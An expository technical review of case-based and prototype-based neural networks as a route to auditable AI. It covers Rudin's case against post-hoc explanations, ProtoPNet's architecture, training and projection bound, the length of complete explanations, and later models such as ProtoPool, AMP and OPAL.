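# Case-Based Reasoning Architectures as a Route to Auditable AI

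## What case-based reasoning is and what an audit asks of a model

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar past case and reusing what was true of it. It developed as a branch of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, in programs that searched files of legal precedents, heart patients or recipes for a match. From 2017 on, researchers built the same idea into neural networks, hoping that the comparison with a known example would also explain the decision. Most of this work concerns images. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on networks that compare parts of an input with learned examples, and counted 42 on images and two on text. They concluded that such models were not yet a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after the fact. By 2026, researchers had applied the idea to language models, including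 PRISM. A system is auditable if an outsider can find out on what grounds it decides and whether those grounds are acceptable. Whether case-based reasoning makes a system auditable depends on how the comparison works.

### Four steps, and why people like them

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided the method into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one of their examples, a physician examines a patient and is reminded of another treated two weeks earlier. Recalling the earlier patient is retrieval, and using that patient's diagnosis and treatment for the new one is reuse. If the treatment fails, the physician looks for the reason and changes the treatment, which is revision. Remembering the outcome for later patients is retention. The example assumes that the two patients share important symptoms rather than an irrelevant trait such as hair colour.

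Some early programs guarded against the hair-colour mistake explicitly. PROTOS, a classifier from the late 1980s, stored how much each feature mattered to a case's solution and used general knowledge about the domain to justify a match. Neural networks learn from data what counts as similar, and nobody writes the reasons down. The image classifiers also run only half the cycle. They find the closest examples and copy their label, which Aamodt and Plaza called "a trivial type of reuse", but they don't repair the answer or store the new case.

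Part of the appeal is psychological. In the position paper *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make this argument for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as loan applications. They start from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people sort things by comparing them with a typical member of a category. A user who sees only a classifier's boundary, or a list of weights for dozens of features, has to do slow arithmetic to make sense of it, whereas recognising a familiar example is quick. If the model's typical case differs from the one the user has in mind, the mismatch should prompt a closer look. Karolczak and Stefanowski favour small groups of related features over whole examples, because people can't take in a row of 500 columns at a glance.

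This argument is about how people think, and it doesn't show that they audit better. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings. Quick recognition could also mislead the auditor. Karolczak and Stefanowski criticize lists of feature weights for giving users a false sense of understanding, but a familiar-looking example might do the same.

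### Explaining afterwards or building the explanation in

A neural network for images passes pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. The backbone turns the picture into a vector, a shorter list of numbers. The latent space is the set of vectors the backbone can produce. Each picture is a point in that space, and training arranges the points so that pictures of the same class tend to lie close together. The head, which is the last stage, turns the vector into one raw score for each class, called a logit. A standard function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

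A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. A common example is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. A model is interpretable by design if the explanation is part of the computation that makes the prediction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that such designs were long confined mostly to simple models with few inputs.

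*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for building the explanation into the model. A post-hoc explanation that matched everything the black box computes would itself be the model and could replace the black box. So any post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, which makes it a poor basis for a parole decision.

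An explanation that agrees with a model's outputs can still misdescribe how the model works, because it can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may well depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, the linear model fit the scores but relied on a feature that COMPAS does not use. Saliency maps can fail to distinguish one class from another. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

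Rudin rejects as a myth the standard objection that interpretable models are less accurate, above all for data with meaningful features. She compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, with a short list of rules that the CORELS algorithm extracted from Florida data. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and they predict no arrest for everyone else. The two models are about equally accurate. Rudin's general argument relies on what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. With finite data this set is often large, and a large set probably contains a simple model. The argument shows only that a simple model is plausible, and Rudin grants that it may be hard to find. She still bases a policy on it, proposing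 that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would oblige organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable methods are.

Rules of this kind do not work for images because a single pixel means nothing, so Rudin turns to case-based reasoning. A network that scores an image by its similarity to prototypes can show the user those prototypes, and it actually computes the score by adding up the similarities.

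### The first neural version

Li, Liu and colleagues, including Rudin, built an early network of this sort in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017). It used an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture and a decoder network rebuilds it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the encoder $f$ reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network had fifteen prototypes in the same latent space, each a list of 40 numbers representing a whole image. For a new picture $x$, it computed the squared distance $\|f(x)-p_j\|^2$ to every prototype $p_j$, multiplied the fifteen distances by a table of weights to get ten logits, and applied softmax. Because the prototypes had the same format as encoded pictures, the decoder could turn each one into an image.

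Training minimised a sum of four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$E$ measures classification error and $R$ the decoder's error in rebuilding pictures. The other two tie the $m$ prototypes to the $n$ training pictures:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\|f(x_i)-p_j\|^2$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and $R_2$ pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing each term on a model that identified the viewing angle of rendered cars. Without $R_1$, the drawn prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without $R_2$, some prototypes were very similar, and the set covered the data poorly.

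The network lost little accuracy. On the digits it scored 99.22%, against 99.23% for a plain convolutional network, and on the cars 93.5% against 94.2%. These tasks are easy, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on harder ones.

In one test, the network gave a picture of a 6 a 99.99% probability of being a 6. The three prototypes closest to the picture, at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, were the three that look like a 6. The calculation is closer to elimination than to the natural reading, "this is a 6 because it looks like those 6s". The weight from each of these prototypes to the digit 6 is about −11, so distance from a prototype lowers its digit's score, and 6 wins because the picture is far from the prototypes of the other digits. Another prototype looks like a 2, but its strongest negative weights go to 7 and 8, so an auditor who saw the drawing without the weights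 would misread it.

The decoder drew every car prototype in the same average colour, and it lost the stripes and collars in pictures of clothing. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decoder fails to produce realistic images when the training set consists of natural photographs. A likely reason is that the method doesn't require a prototype to match a real picture, so the decoder may have to draw a point that lies between several pictures. Photographs also have far more detail to get wrong than digits. Chen and colleagues removed the decoder. Their bird classifier, ProtoPNet, has a training step called projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training example. The prototype can then be shown as the corresponding piece of the training image.

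### What the last layer leaves out

Based on the layer sizes that Li and colleagues give, the encoder in the digit network has about 21,600 weights and the final table has 150. The explanation covers only the 150 weights in the table. It doesn't show how the encoder produces its output, and the encoder is as opaque as any other neural network.

This is the main reply to Rudin, and several groups have made it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, observe that a short linear formula stops being interpretable once its inputs are complex learned vectors. They consider transparency necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because someone still has to interpret what the model reveals, and whether they can depends on who they are. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable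 RBF Classifier Foundations*, apply the point to prototype networks. A black box defines the latent space, so nobody knows why two samples lie close together in it. Closeness there also need not match any similarity people can see, as *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) had already pointed out. Saralajew and colleagues call it misleading to describe such models as interpretable, and say they are at best "partially interpretable", and only if the head is well designed.

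The reply is right about the backbone, but this narrows Rudin's argument without refuting it. The CORELS rules use age and prior offences, which people understood before any model existed, whereas a prototype network uses distances whose meaning is determined by its backbone. Those distances are used to compute the prediction, which gives the network an advantage over a saliency map, but they don't explain why an input counts as similar to a prototype. Li and colleagues claimed only that their own network lets a user "partially trace" the path of a classification. Rudin herself describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

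### Cases, prototypes and plain vectors

What the network compares the input with also matters. The oldest method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, stores its training examples, finds the few closest to the new input and takes their majority label. An auditor can look up each of those examples. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, lists two drawbacks: the search can be slow, and the nearest example may be a poor representative of its class. Prototypes address both by reducing the training set to a few typical points.

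Prototypes vary in how firmly they are tied to real examples. In Li's network, $R_1$ keeps them near training pictures. In ProtoPNet, projection makes them identical to pieces of training pictures. In other models, a prototype is only a vector of parameters, which training adjusts like any other weight, and it need not match any real example. Saralajew and colleagues note that recent image models, including PIP-Net and LucidPPN, no longer use projection. A developer can still illustrate such a prototype by displaying the training patches nearest to it, but the model does not compare anything with those patches.

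### Four questions for an audit

Anyone auditing a case-based model needs to know whether the explanation is what the model computes, whether a person can read it, whether it leads back to training data, and whether acting on it corrects the model. A model may do well on one of these and badly on another.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and a prototype head does not guarantee this. Saralajew and colleagues found that PIP-Net, trained on bird photographs, used an average weight of 14.1 for blue jays and 8.7 for green jays. When weights differ this much, a weak match can contribute more to the output than a strong one, so the prototype that most resembles the input may not be the one that decided the class.

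Readability depends on what people can do with the explanation. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a user who sees a highlighted wing beside a prototype wing cannot tell from this whether the match rests on colour, shape or texture. One measure of readability is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from its explanation.

A link to the training data lets an auditor find the record behind a decision and ask whether that record should have been included. Stored cases and projected prototypes provide this link, but with free vectors the auditor has to rely on training data attribution, which estimates which training examples made a given output likely. Even a projected prototype links to only one example, although the whole training set shaped the backbone. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that in medicine and finance, displaying real records can expose the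 people in them.

Correction is the hardest audit requirement to guarantee. Rudin describes a chest x-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which reflected the equipment rather than the patient's condition. In a prototype model, such a shortcut might appear as a spurious prototype, one that captures something correlated with the class in the training data but irrelevant to the task. Someone could then delete it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* considers a prototype for stray text in mammograms and warns that deleting it may leave some classes with more prototypes than others and bias the model towards them. Replacing it with a better prototype without retraining the model from scratch was still an open problem in 2021. Deletion also leaves the backbone unchanged, so the stray text may still affect the prediction through the remaining prototypes.

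## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by comparing parts

ProtoPNet identifies a bird's species by comparing small regions of a photograph with small regions of training photographs. Li's digit network compared whole images, so a match could not show which feature had mattered. Chen and colleagues wanted explanations more like an ornithologist's, which might point to a sparrow's head and the bars on its wing. They trained the network on CUB-200-2011, a standard photo dataset of 200 bird species with only about 30 training images per species, and added rotated, skewed and mirrored copies. They used only species labels, with no annotations of heads or wings, so the network has to learn which parts are useful.

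### From a photograph to a score

The paper's first example is a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone is an ordinary image network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Two small layers are added at the end, and the whole network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, all between 0 and 1, and represents one patch of the picture. When the grid is laid over the photograph, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

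Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. A prototype is a single vector of the same length as those in the grid. The network computes the squared distance $d^2$ from every prototype to every patch, 98,000 distances for one photograph, and converts each into a similarity:

$$s = \log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype match exactly. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores about 0.10. The score rises steeply for very close matches but differs little among poor ones.

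For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, a step called max pooling. In the sparrow example, a prototype for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954, and one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar-looking species, scores 1.447. With the same $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. The second squared distance is about 16 times the first, yet the second score is more than a third of the first. Max pooling also discards position, so a head prototype would score just as highly if a patch of branch in the corner of the image matched it equally well.

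To show where a match lies, ProtoPNet uses all 49 similarities for that prototype. It stretches the 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph, displays it as a heat map and draws a box around the hottest area. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024) report in *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* that the usual stretching method is cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the known ones. The stretched map has about 50,000 pixels and looks precise, but it contains only 49 measurements. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that such maps assume that each vector describes one local region of the image. *Keep the Faith* (2023) concluded that the maps give no insight into how the network transformed the image.

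The last layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by a table of weights and adds them up into one logit per species. Chen and colleagues work through the sum for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker:

| Species considered | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | all prototypes | | 32.736 |
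| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | all prototypes | | 16.886 |

Anyone with a calculator can check these products. An attention map shows which region of an image a network's output comes from, but it doesn't include a known example to compare that region with. ProtoPNet's printed explanation is incomplete, though, because it shows three prototypes for each species, and the three for the red-bellied woodpecker supply only about half of that species' points.

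### Three stages of training

In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Chen and colleagues fix the last layer for the time being. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for each of the other 199. The training objective adds two costs to the classification error, each multiplied by a constant that sets its importance:

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\in \mathrm{patches}(f(x_i))}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

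$$\mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\in \mathrm{patches}(f(x_i))}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its species and $P_{y_i}$ the set of prototypes for that species. The cluster cost, Clst, is low when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. It works roughly like the term $R_2$ in Li's network, but it uses patches and compares them only with prototypes of the same species. The separation cost, Sep, has a minus sign, so it is low when all patches of an image are far from the prototypes of other species.

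The separation cost matters more to someone reading the explanations. Without it, a prototype could represent a brown wing that a dozen sparrows share, and matching that wing would be poor evidence for any one of them. The negative weights in the last layer also discourage such prototypes. The learned prototypes should therefore show what distinguishes a species from the other 199, which may differ from what a field guide would list. However, a patch of background that regularly appears with one species and rarely with others satisfies both costs, because neither requires a prototype to show part of a bird.

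The second stage is projection. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch vector from any training image of its own species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

$Z_j$ is the set of all such patch vectors. In their released code, *ProtoPNet*, Chen, Li and colleagues run this step on the original photographs and leave out the rotated and skewed copies. An auditor can therefore trace every prototype to an actual photograph. The step does not prevent two prototypes of a species from landing on the same patch, which would make one redundant.

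The third stage changes only the last layer. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute size of every weight that connects a prototype to a species other than its own. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, 398,000 of the layer's 400,000 weights are penalised, which drives them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B", which is close to how Li's digit network worked. Once these weights are near zero, a reader can account for nearly all of a species' logit with its own ten prototypes. Because the backbone and prototypes are fixed at this stage, the optimisation problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior solution. Chen and colleagues report that this stage also improves accuracy after projection.

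To check the trained latent space, Chen and colleagues looked up the prototypes nearest to test images. For a ringed kingfisher and a cerulean warbler, the three nearest all belonged to the right species. They also looked up the patches in the training and test images that were nearest to a given prototype. The patches nearest one prototype all showed the white chest of a parakeet auklet, and those nearest another showed the body of a lazuli bunting. This second search is especially useful in an audit because it shows what a prototype responds to across many pictures. These are selected examples, though, and the paper does not measure how interpretable the prototypes are overall. Chen and colleagues explain that this would need a large dataset with detailed labels suited to the network's task, and they rely instead on the resemblance between the network's procedure and human reasoning.

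### Can projection change the prediction?

Projection moves the prototypes after the backbone has adapted to them, so it could change what the network predicts. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that bounds this effect for an image the network classifies correctly. Let $b$ be a prototype before projection, $a$ the same prototype afterwards and $z$ the patch of the image nearest to $b$. The theorem assumes that $z$ is also the patch nearest to $a$, that every species has the same number $m'$ of prototypes, and that the last layer's weights are 1 between each prototype and its own species and 0 elsewhere.

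The remaining assumptions limit how far the prototypes move. There must be a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 such that every prototype of a wrong species satisfies

$$\|a-b\| \le \theta\,\|z-b\| - \sqrt{\epsilon}, \qquad \theta = \min\left(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1,\ 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2-\delta}}\right)$$

and every prototype of the right species satisfies

$$\|a-b\| \le \left(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1\right)\|z-b\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-b\| \le \sqrt{1-\delta}.$$

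Under these assumptions, projection lowers the logit of the right species by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and raises the logit of any other species by at most the same amount. If the top two logits are at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart, the prediction cannot change.

For ten prototypes per species, $\Delta_{\max}$ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 depending on $\delta$, so the guarantee applies only when the top species leads by at least about 14 to 16. In the woodpecker example, the red-bellied woodpecker leads the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.9, which is enough for only some values of $\delta$. The first version of the paper used a network with twelve prototypes per species, for which the required lead is at least 16.6. In its example, a Lincoln's sparrow leads a Henslow's sparrow by only 7.9. Both leads come from finished networks, while the theorem concerns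 logits before projection, so they are only a rough guide to how often the guarantee would apply.

The conditions are also strict. At $\delta = 0.5$, a prototype of the right species may move by at most 22% of its distance to the patch, and a prototype of a wrong species by at most 18%. All ten prototypes of the right species must also lie within a squared distance of 0.5 of some patch, which gives each a similarity score of at least 1.1. A photograph that doesn't show the bird's head could easily fail to meet this last condition.

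Part of the weakness comes from the proof, which combines a factor of $1+\delta$ for a prototype that moves away from the patch with a factor of $2-\delta$ for one that moves closer, although no prototype can do both. A prototype of the right species loses similarity only by moving away, by at most $\log(1+\delta)$, and a prototype of a wrong species gains similarity only by moving closer, by at most $\log(2-\delta)$. Ten such losses and ten such gains total at most $\Delta_{\max}$, so a gap of 7 to 8 would be enough under the same assumptions. *ProtoPShare* (2020), which merges similar prototypes to reduce their number, uses a bound of the same form for the effect of a merge.

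The theorem's assumption about the last layer is a more serious problem. During projection, the weights between a prototype and the other species are still −0.5, and the third stage brings them close to zero only afterwards. Each logit therefore depends on the movements of all 2,000 prototypes, but the theorem covers only ten of them. A developer can check the effect of projection by running the test images through the network before and after it and counting the changed predictions. For an audit, the theorem matters less than the fact that the final network uses the projected prototypes. Even if projection changed many predictions, the displayed patches would still be the ones that the network compares with new images.

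### Accuracy, with and without a box around the bird

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with plain networks that had the same backbones. The figures below are percentages of test images classified correctly, for photographs cropped to the bird:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
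| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

The prototypes improved accuracy for the weakest of these backbones and lowered it by between two and three and a half percentage points for the other three. Chen and colleagues call this comparable accuracy, which is fair for a first attempt, but a three-point loss means that the model misidentifies about one more bird in every 33.

Differences of this size depend on how the researchers train each network. In the first version by Chen and colleagues, the result for VGG-16 on cropped images was reversed, with ProtoPNet at 74.5% and the plain network at 76.4%, a figure they took from an earlier publication. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) later used the same design to reach the best accuracy of any part-prototype model on these birds up to that time, by tuning the training settings and comparing the angle between vectors instead of their distance.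 Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, found that comparing angles also makes the original network much less sensitive to those settings. Some of the loss in 2019 may therefore have come from poor tuning rather than from the prototypes.

Cropping affects accuracy more than the choice between the two kinds of network. The dataset comes with a box around each bird, and the released code uses these boxes to crop both training and test images. Single ProtoPNets that worked on full photographs scored between 72.7% and 75.7%. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to locate the bird before cropping the image, so the scores on full photographs better indicate the accuracy a user would get from the network alone.

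The first version of the paper also reported a test on mammograms, where the reason for an answer matters more. The network had to tell malignant from benign growths in regions that the dataset had already marked. It classified 82.6% of 328 test cases correctly, against 84.0% for a plain VGG-16 in another publication, a difference of about five cases. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, was 0.86 against 0.89. In one correctly classified case, the image and the three closest malignant prototypes had a similar scatter of irregular calcium deposits. The closest benign prototype also matched, because it contained a similarly large volume of calcium, so the explanation showed evidence for both diagnoses. With so few test images and a borrowed baseline, the experiment shows little more than that the method can run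 on medical images. The 2019 version replaced the mammogram test with one on photographs of cars.

### The length of a complete explanation

Chen and colleagues reached their highest accuracy on the birds, 84.8% on cropped images, by combining several ProtoPNets. The combined model adds up the networks' logits, so its result is still a visible sum of weighted similarities. However, the explanation grows with every network. Three networks with ten prototypes per species have 30 for each species, so a reader who wants to know why one species scored higher than another has 60 comparisons to look at instead of 20. Each network also has its own backbone and latent space, so a similarity of 3 may not mean the same thing in two networks. Combining plain networks usually raises their accuracy too, so 84.8% is a poor figure to compare with the accuracy of single plain networks.

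Even for a single network, a short explanation can leave out what decided the case. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up classifier that uses five prototypes to tell royal penguins from emperors. In one image, the best match by far is a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. The weighted sums are 115 for the royal penguin and 47 for the emperor, so the image is classified as a royal penguin. A second image can have the same beak score together with scores of 6 and 7 for two emperor prototypes. Its sums are 115 for the royal penguin and 137 for the emperor, so it is classified as an emperor, even though the best match is the same and the one-prototype explanation would still be "It has a royal penguin's beak".

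Soria and colleagues then asked how many prototypes an explanation must list to guarantee the model's answer. They list prototypes from the highest score down and allow every unlisted prototype to have any score from zero up to the lowest score listed so far. The list is complete when no combination of those scores would make another class win. A complete list needed 239 prototypes on average for a ProtoPNet they trained on the 200 bird species, and 25 for one trained on cars. The average was above ten, the number of prototypes per class, on every dataset except handwritten digits. They conclude that nearly all explanations in the original style are misleading, and that complete ones are arguably too long for people to interpret.

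The criterion is strict because it must hold for every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph of a bird would produce. A reader may therefore need far fewer than 239 prototypes to understand a typical decision. Soria and colleagues tried to exclude some impossible combinations using the known distances between prototypes. This method counts pairs of a patch and a prototype, and it still needed an average of 671 pairs for correctly classified birds. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the approach to networks that calculate similarity in other ways.

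Explanations were longer when the network was wrong. For birds, they contained 217 prototypes on average after a correct answer and 352 after an incorrect one. For cars, the averages were 12 and 141. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long explanation as a sign that the prediction is uncertain, which would not require anyone to read it.

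## Later image models: accuracy, number of prototypes and scale

ProtoPNet reduced accuracy by 2 to 3.5 percentage points on most backbones, and it needed 2,000 prototypes to distinguish 200 bird species. By 2026 the loss on recent backbones had shrunk to about one point or less, and one model described any ImageNet photograph with at most 16 concepts from a set of 1,024. Some of the newer models achieved these results by tying prototypes less closely to training examples, which leaves an auditor less able to trace their decisions back to the data.

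Most of this work is on images. Elhadri and colleagues started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and found 42 on images, four on sequences, two on text, and one each on graphs, sound, video, image-and-language data and other mixed data. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. The reviewers suspect that hard open problems may have stalled the field, but add that their search may have missed papers.

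### Sharing prototypes and showing more examples

ProtoTree (2021) replaced the weighted sum of scores with a binary decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and a photograph goes down one branch if it has a matching patch and down the other if it doesn't, until it reaches a leaf that gives the species. The reader follows a single path instead of adding up points. But a path can include steps such as "has no red crown", which is the reasoning by absence that Chen and colleagues had tried to remove from ProtoPNet. The tree also transfers poorly. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProtoTree classified only 17.5% of flower photographs correctly, against 95.6% for a plain network.

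ProtoPool (2022) keeps the sum but lets species share a pool of prototypes. Early in training, each prototype belongs to several species to varying degrees, and by the end these degrees have become fixed assignments. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) retrained ProtoPool and ProtoPNet on the DenseNet-161 backbone. ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy with 202 prototypes, and ProtoPNet reached 80.1% with 2,000. The drawback of sharing is that a patch from one species can serve as evidence for another. In one of the paper's examples, ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow, and it's hard to see why.

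Ma and colleagues tried to make such matches clearer by showing several training patches for each prototype. In their method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in latent space with a centre $c$ and a size $r$, and its similarity to an image with patches $z$ is

$$s=\max_{z}\ \min\left(\log\frac{\|z-c\|^2+1}{\|z-c\|^2+\epsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\epsilon}\right)$$

The second term caps the score, so every patch inside the ball matches equally well. Any training patch in the ball can therefore illustrate the prototype, and the method needs no projection step. One added loss term pulls several prototypes of the right species towards each training image, and another keeps the balls small. At the end, the method drops any ball that contains no training patch, so the starting size matters. In one test, a starting size of 4.0 left only 61 prototypes and an accuracy of 81.5%, while 4.5 left 188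 and 85.2%.

Accuracy otherwise stayed close to that of the original models. The extra patches can correct the impression given by a single one. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the match was based on the red throat. The patches in the ProtoConcepts ball showed red or grey throats, which suggests that the match was based on something broader, such as the grey head and the way it meets the body. Ma and colleagues concede that the viewer still has to work out what the patches have in common.

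### Prototype collapse

Nothing in ProtoPNet's training requires a species' ten prototypes to differ. As a result, several prototypes of a class settle on the same region, a problem called prototype collapse. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a species for which six of the ten prototypes cover nearly identical wing patterns. The explanation then lists six matches and adds up their points, although they are only one piece of evidence.

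Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace the problem to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of ordinary classifiers. A network trained to separate classes does so partly by moving the vectors of each class towards their mean. If all patch vectors of a class reached the mean $\mu_c$, then $\mu_c$ would also be the best position for all of that class's prototypes. In this limiting case the network could not tell one part from another, so any remedy has to spread out the patch vectors as well as the prototypes.

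Earlier models such as TesNet (2021) used penalties to push a class's prototypes towards right angles. Jia and colleagues argue that the classification error can overpower a penalty, and they make the right angles compulsory. In their model, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), the prototypes of class $c$ are the columns $u_{c,k}$ of a matrix $U_c$ that must satisfy

$$U_c^{\top}U_c = I$$

Every prototype then has length one and is perpendicular to the others, so no two can coincide. Mathematicians call the set of all such matrices a Stiefel manifold, and the training procedure returns $U_c$ to this set after each step. With $f_{h,w}$ as the patch vector at position $(h,w)$, the score of a class is

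$$z_c=\sum_{k}\sigma_{c,k}\,\max_{h,w}\left(u_{c,k}^{\top}f_{h,w}\right)^2$$

The weights $\sigma_{c,k}$ cannot be negative, and a penalty sets the unneeded ones to exactly zero. Each class starts with ten prototypes, but most bird images use three and most car images use four.

Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same patch, because one vector can have a large component in several directions. Jia and colleagues therefore add separate penalties for spread-out and overlapping heat maps. The perpendicularity requirement contributed most to accuracy. Without it, accuracy on the birds fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, whereas removing the overlap penalty lowered it by only 0.3 points.

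OPAL goes further and fixes the prototypes before training starts. With 200 species and five prototypes each, the network produces 1,000 numbers for every location in the image, and each prototype is one of the 1,000 axes. A softmax makes the numbers at each location sum to one, so a location cannot strongly support several prototypes at once. The network keeps the highest value on each axis, scales the resulting vector to length one and measures its distance to a fixed target for each species. Each target weights its species' five axes equally, so evidence concentrated on one axis produces only 45% of the similarity that the same amount would produce if spread evenly over all five.

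Carretero and colleagues measure collapse by checking whether a class's prototypes peak at different locations. The score runs from 0%, when all the locations differ, to 100%, when they are all the same. Across five datasets, the average score was between 72% and 94% without the softmax and between 0.1% and 4.9% with it. But two neighbouring cells on the same wing count as different locations, so prototypes with a low score may still show the same part. With ten prototypes per class, a few drifted to the background.

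Lin and Wright use attention, which lets the vector at each location take in information from other locations. Their network runs ten attention heads in parallel, and each head has its own prototype for every species. Since the heads tend to pick up different patterns, the prototypes should differ too. They score diversity from 0 to 1 by how evenly prototypes spread over labelled bird parts and how little they overlap. ProtoPNet scored 0.152 and the ten-head network scored 0.277. Adding a penalty for responses outside the bird's outline raised the network's score to 0.427, a larger gain than the heads gave.

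AMP and OPAL also drop ProtoPNet's direct comparison with training patches. AMP finds the best-matching training patch for each direction only to illustrate that direction. OPAL compares an image with a prototype by reading one output of the network, and the patches it displays show where other images respond most strongly on the same axis.

### Transformers and frozen backbones

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and represents each by a vector called a token. Attention mixes the tokens in every layer, and an extra token collects a summary of the whole image. Prototype models for transformers compare prototypes with the tokens of the squares. ProtoViT (2024) breaks each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift to fit the object, and drops irrelevant pieces. Because attention mixes the tokens, a token at the position of a bird's wing may also carry information about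 the head or the branch behind it, so a box around that square is weaker evidence of what the model used.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the backbone frozen, so training doesn't change it. The first stage learns a codebook, a list of vectors that summarises the backbone's patch vectors. Each patch vector is assigned to the code at the smallest angle to it, and each code moves towards the patch vectors assigned to it. The second stage learns non-negative weights from codes to classes. Freezing the backbone nearly halved the training time per pass through the bird data. The paper describes the codes as grounded in the training data, but a code lies among many patch vectors and need not equal any of them, whereas a projected prototype must equal one.

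ProtoQuant spreads its evidence across many codes. On the birds, it scored 87.8% with all 3,000 codes, but accuracy fell to 67.2% when each species could use only its ten most heavily weighted codes. Further training after this cut raised accuracy to 86.1%, so short explanations are possible if the model is trained for them.

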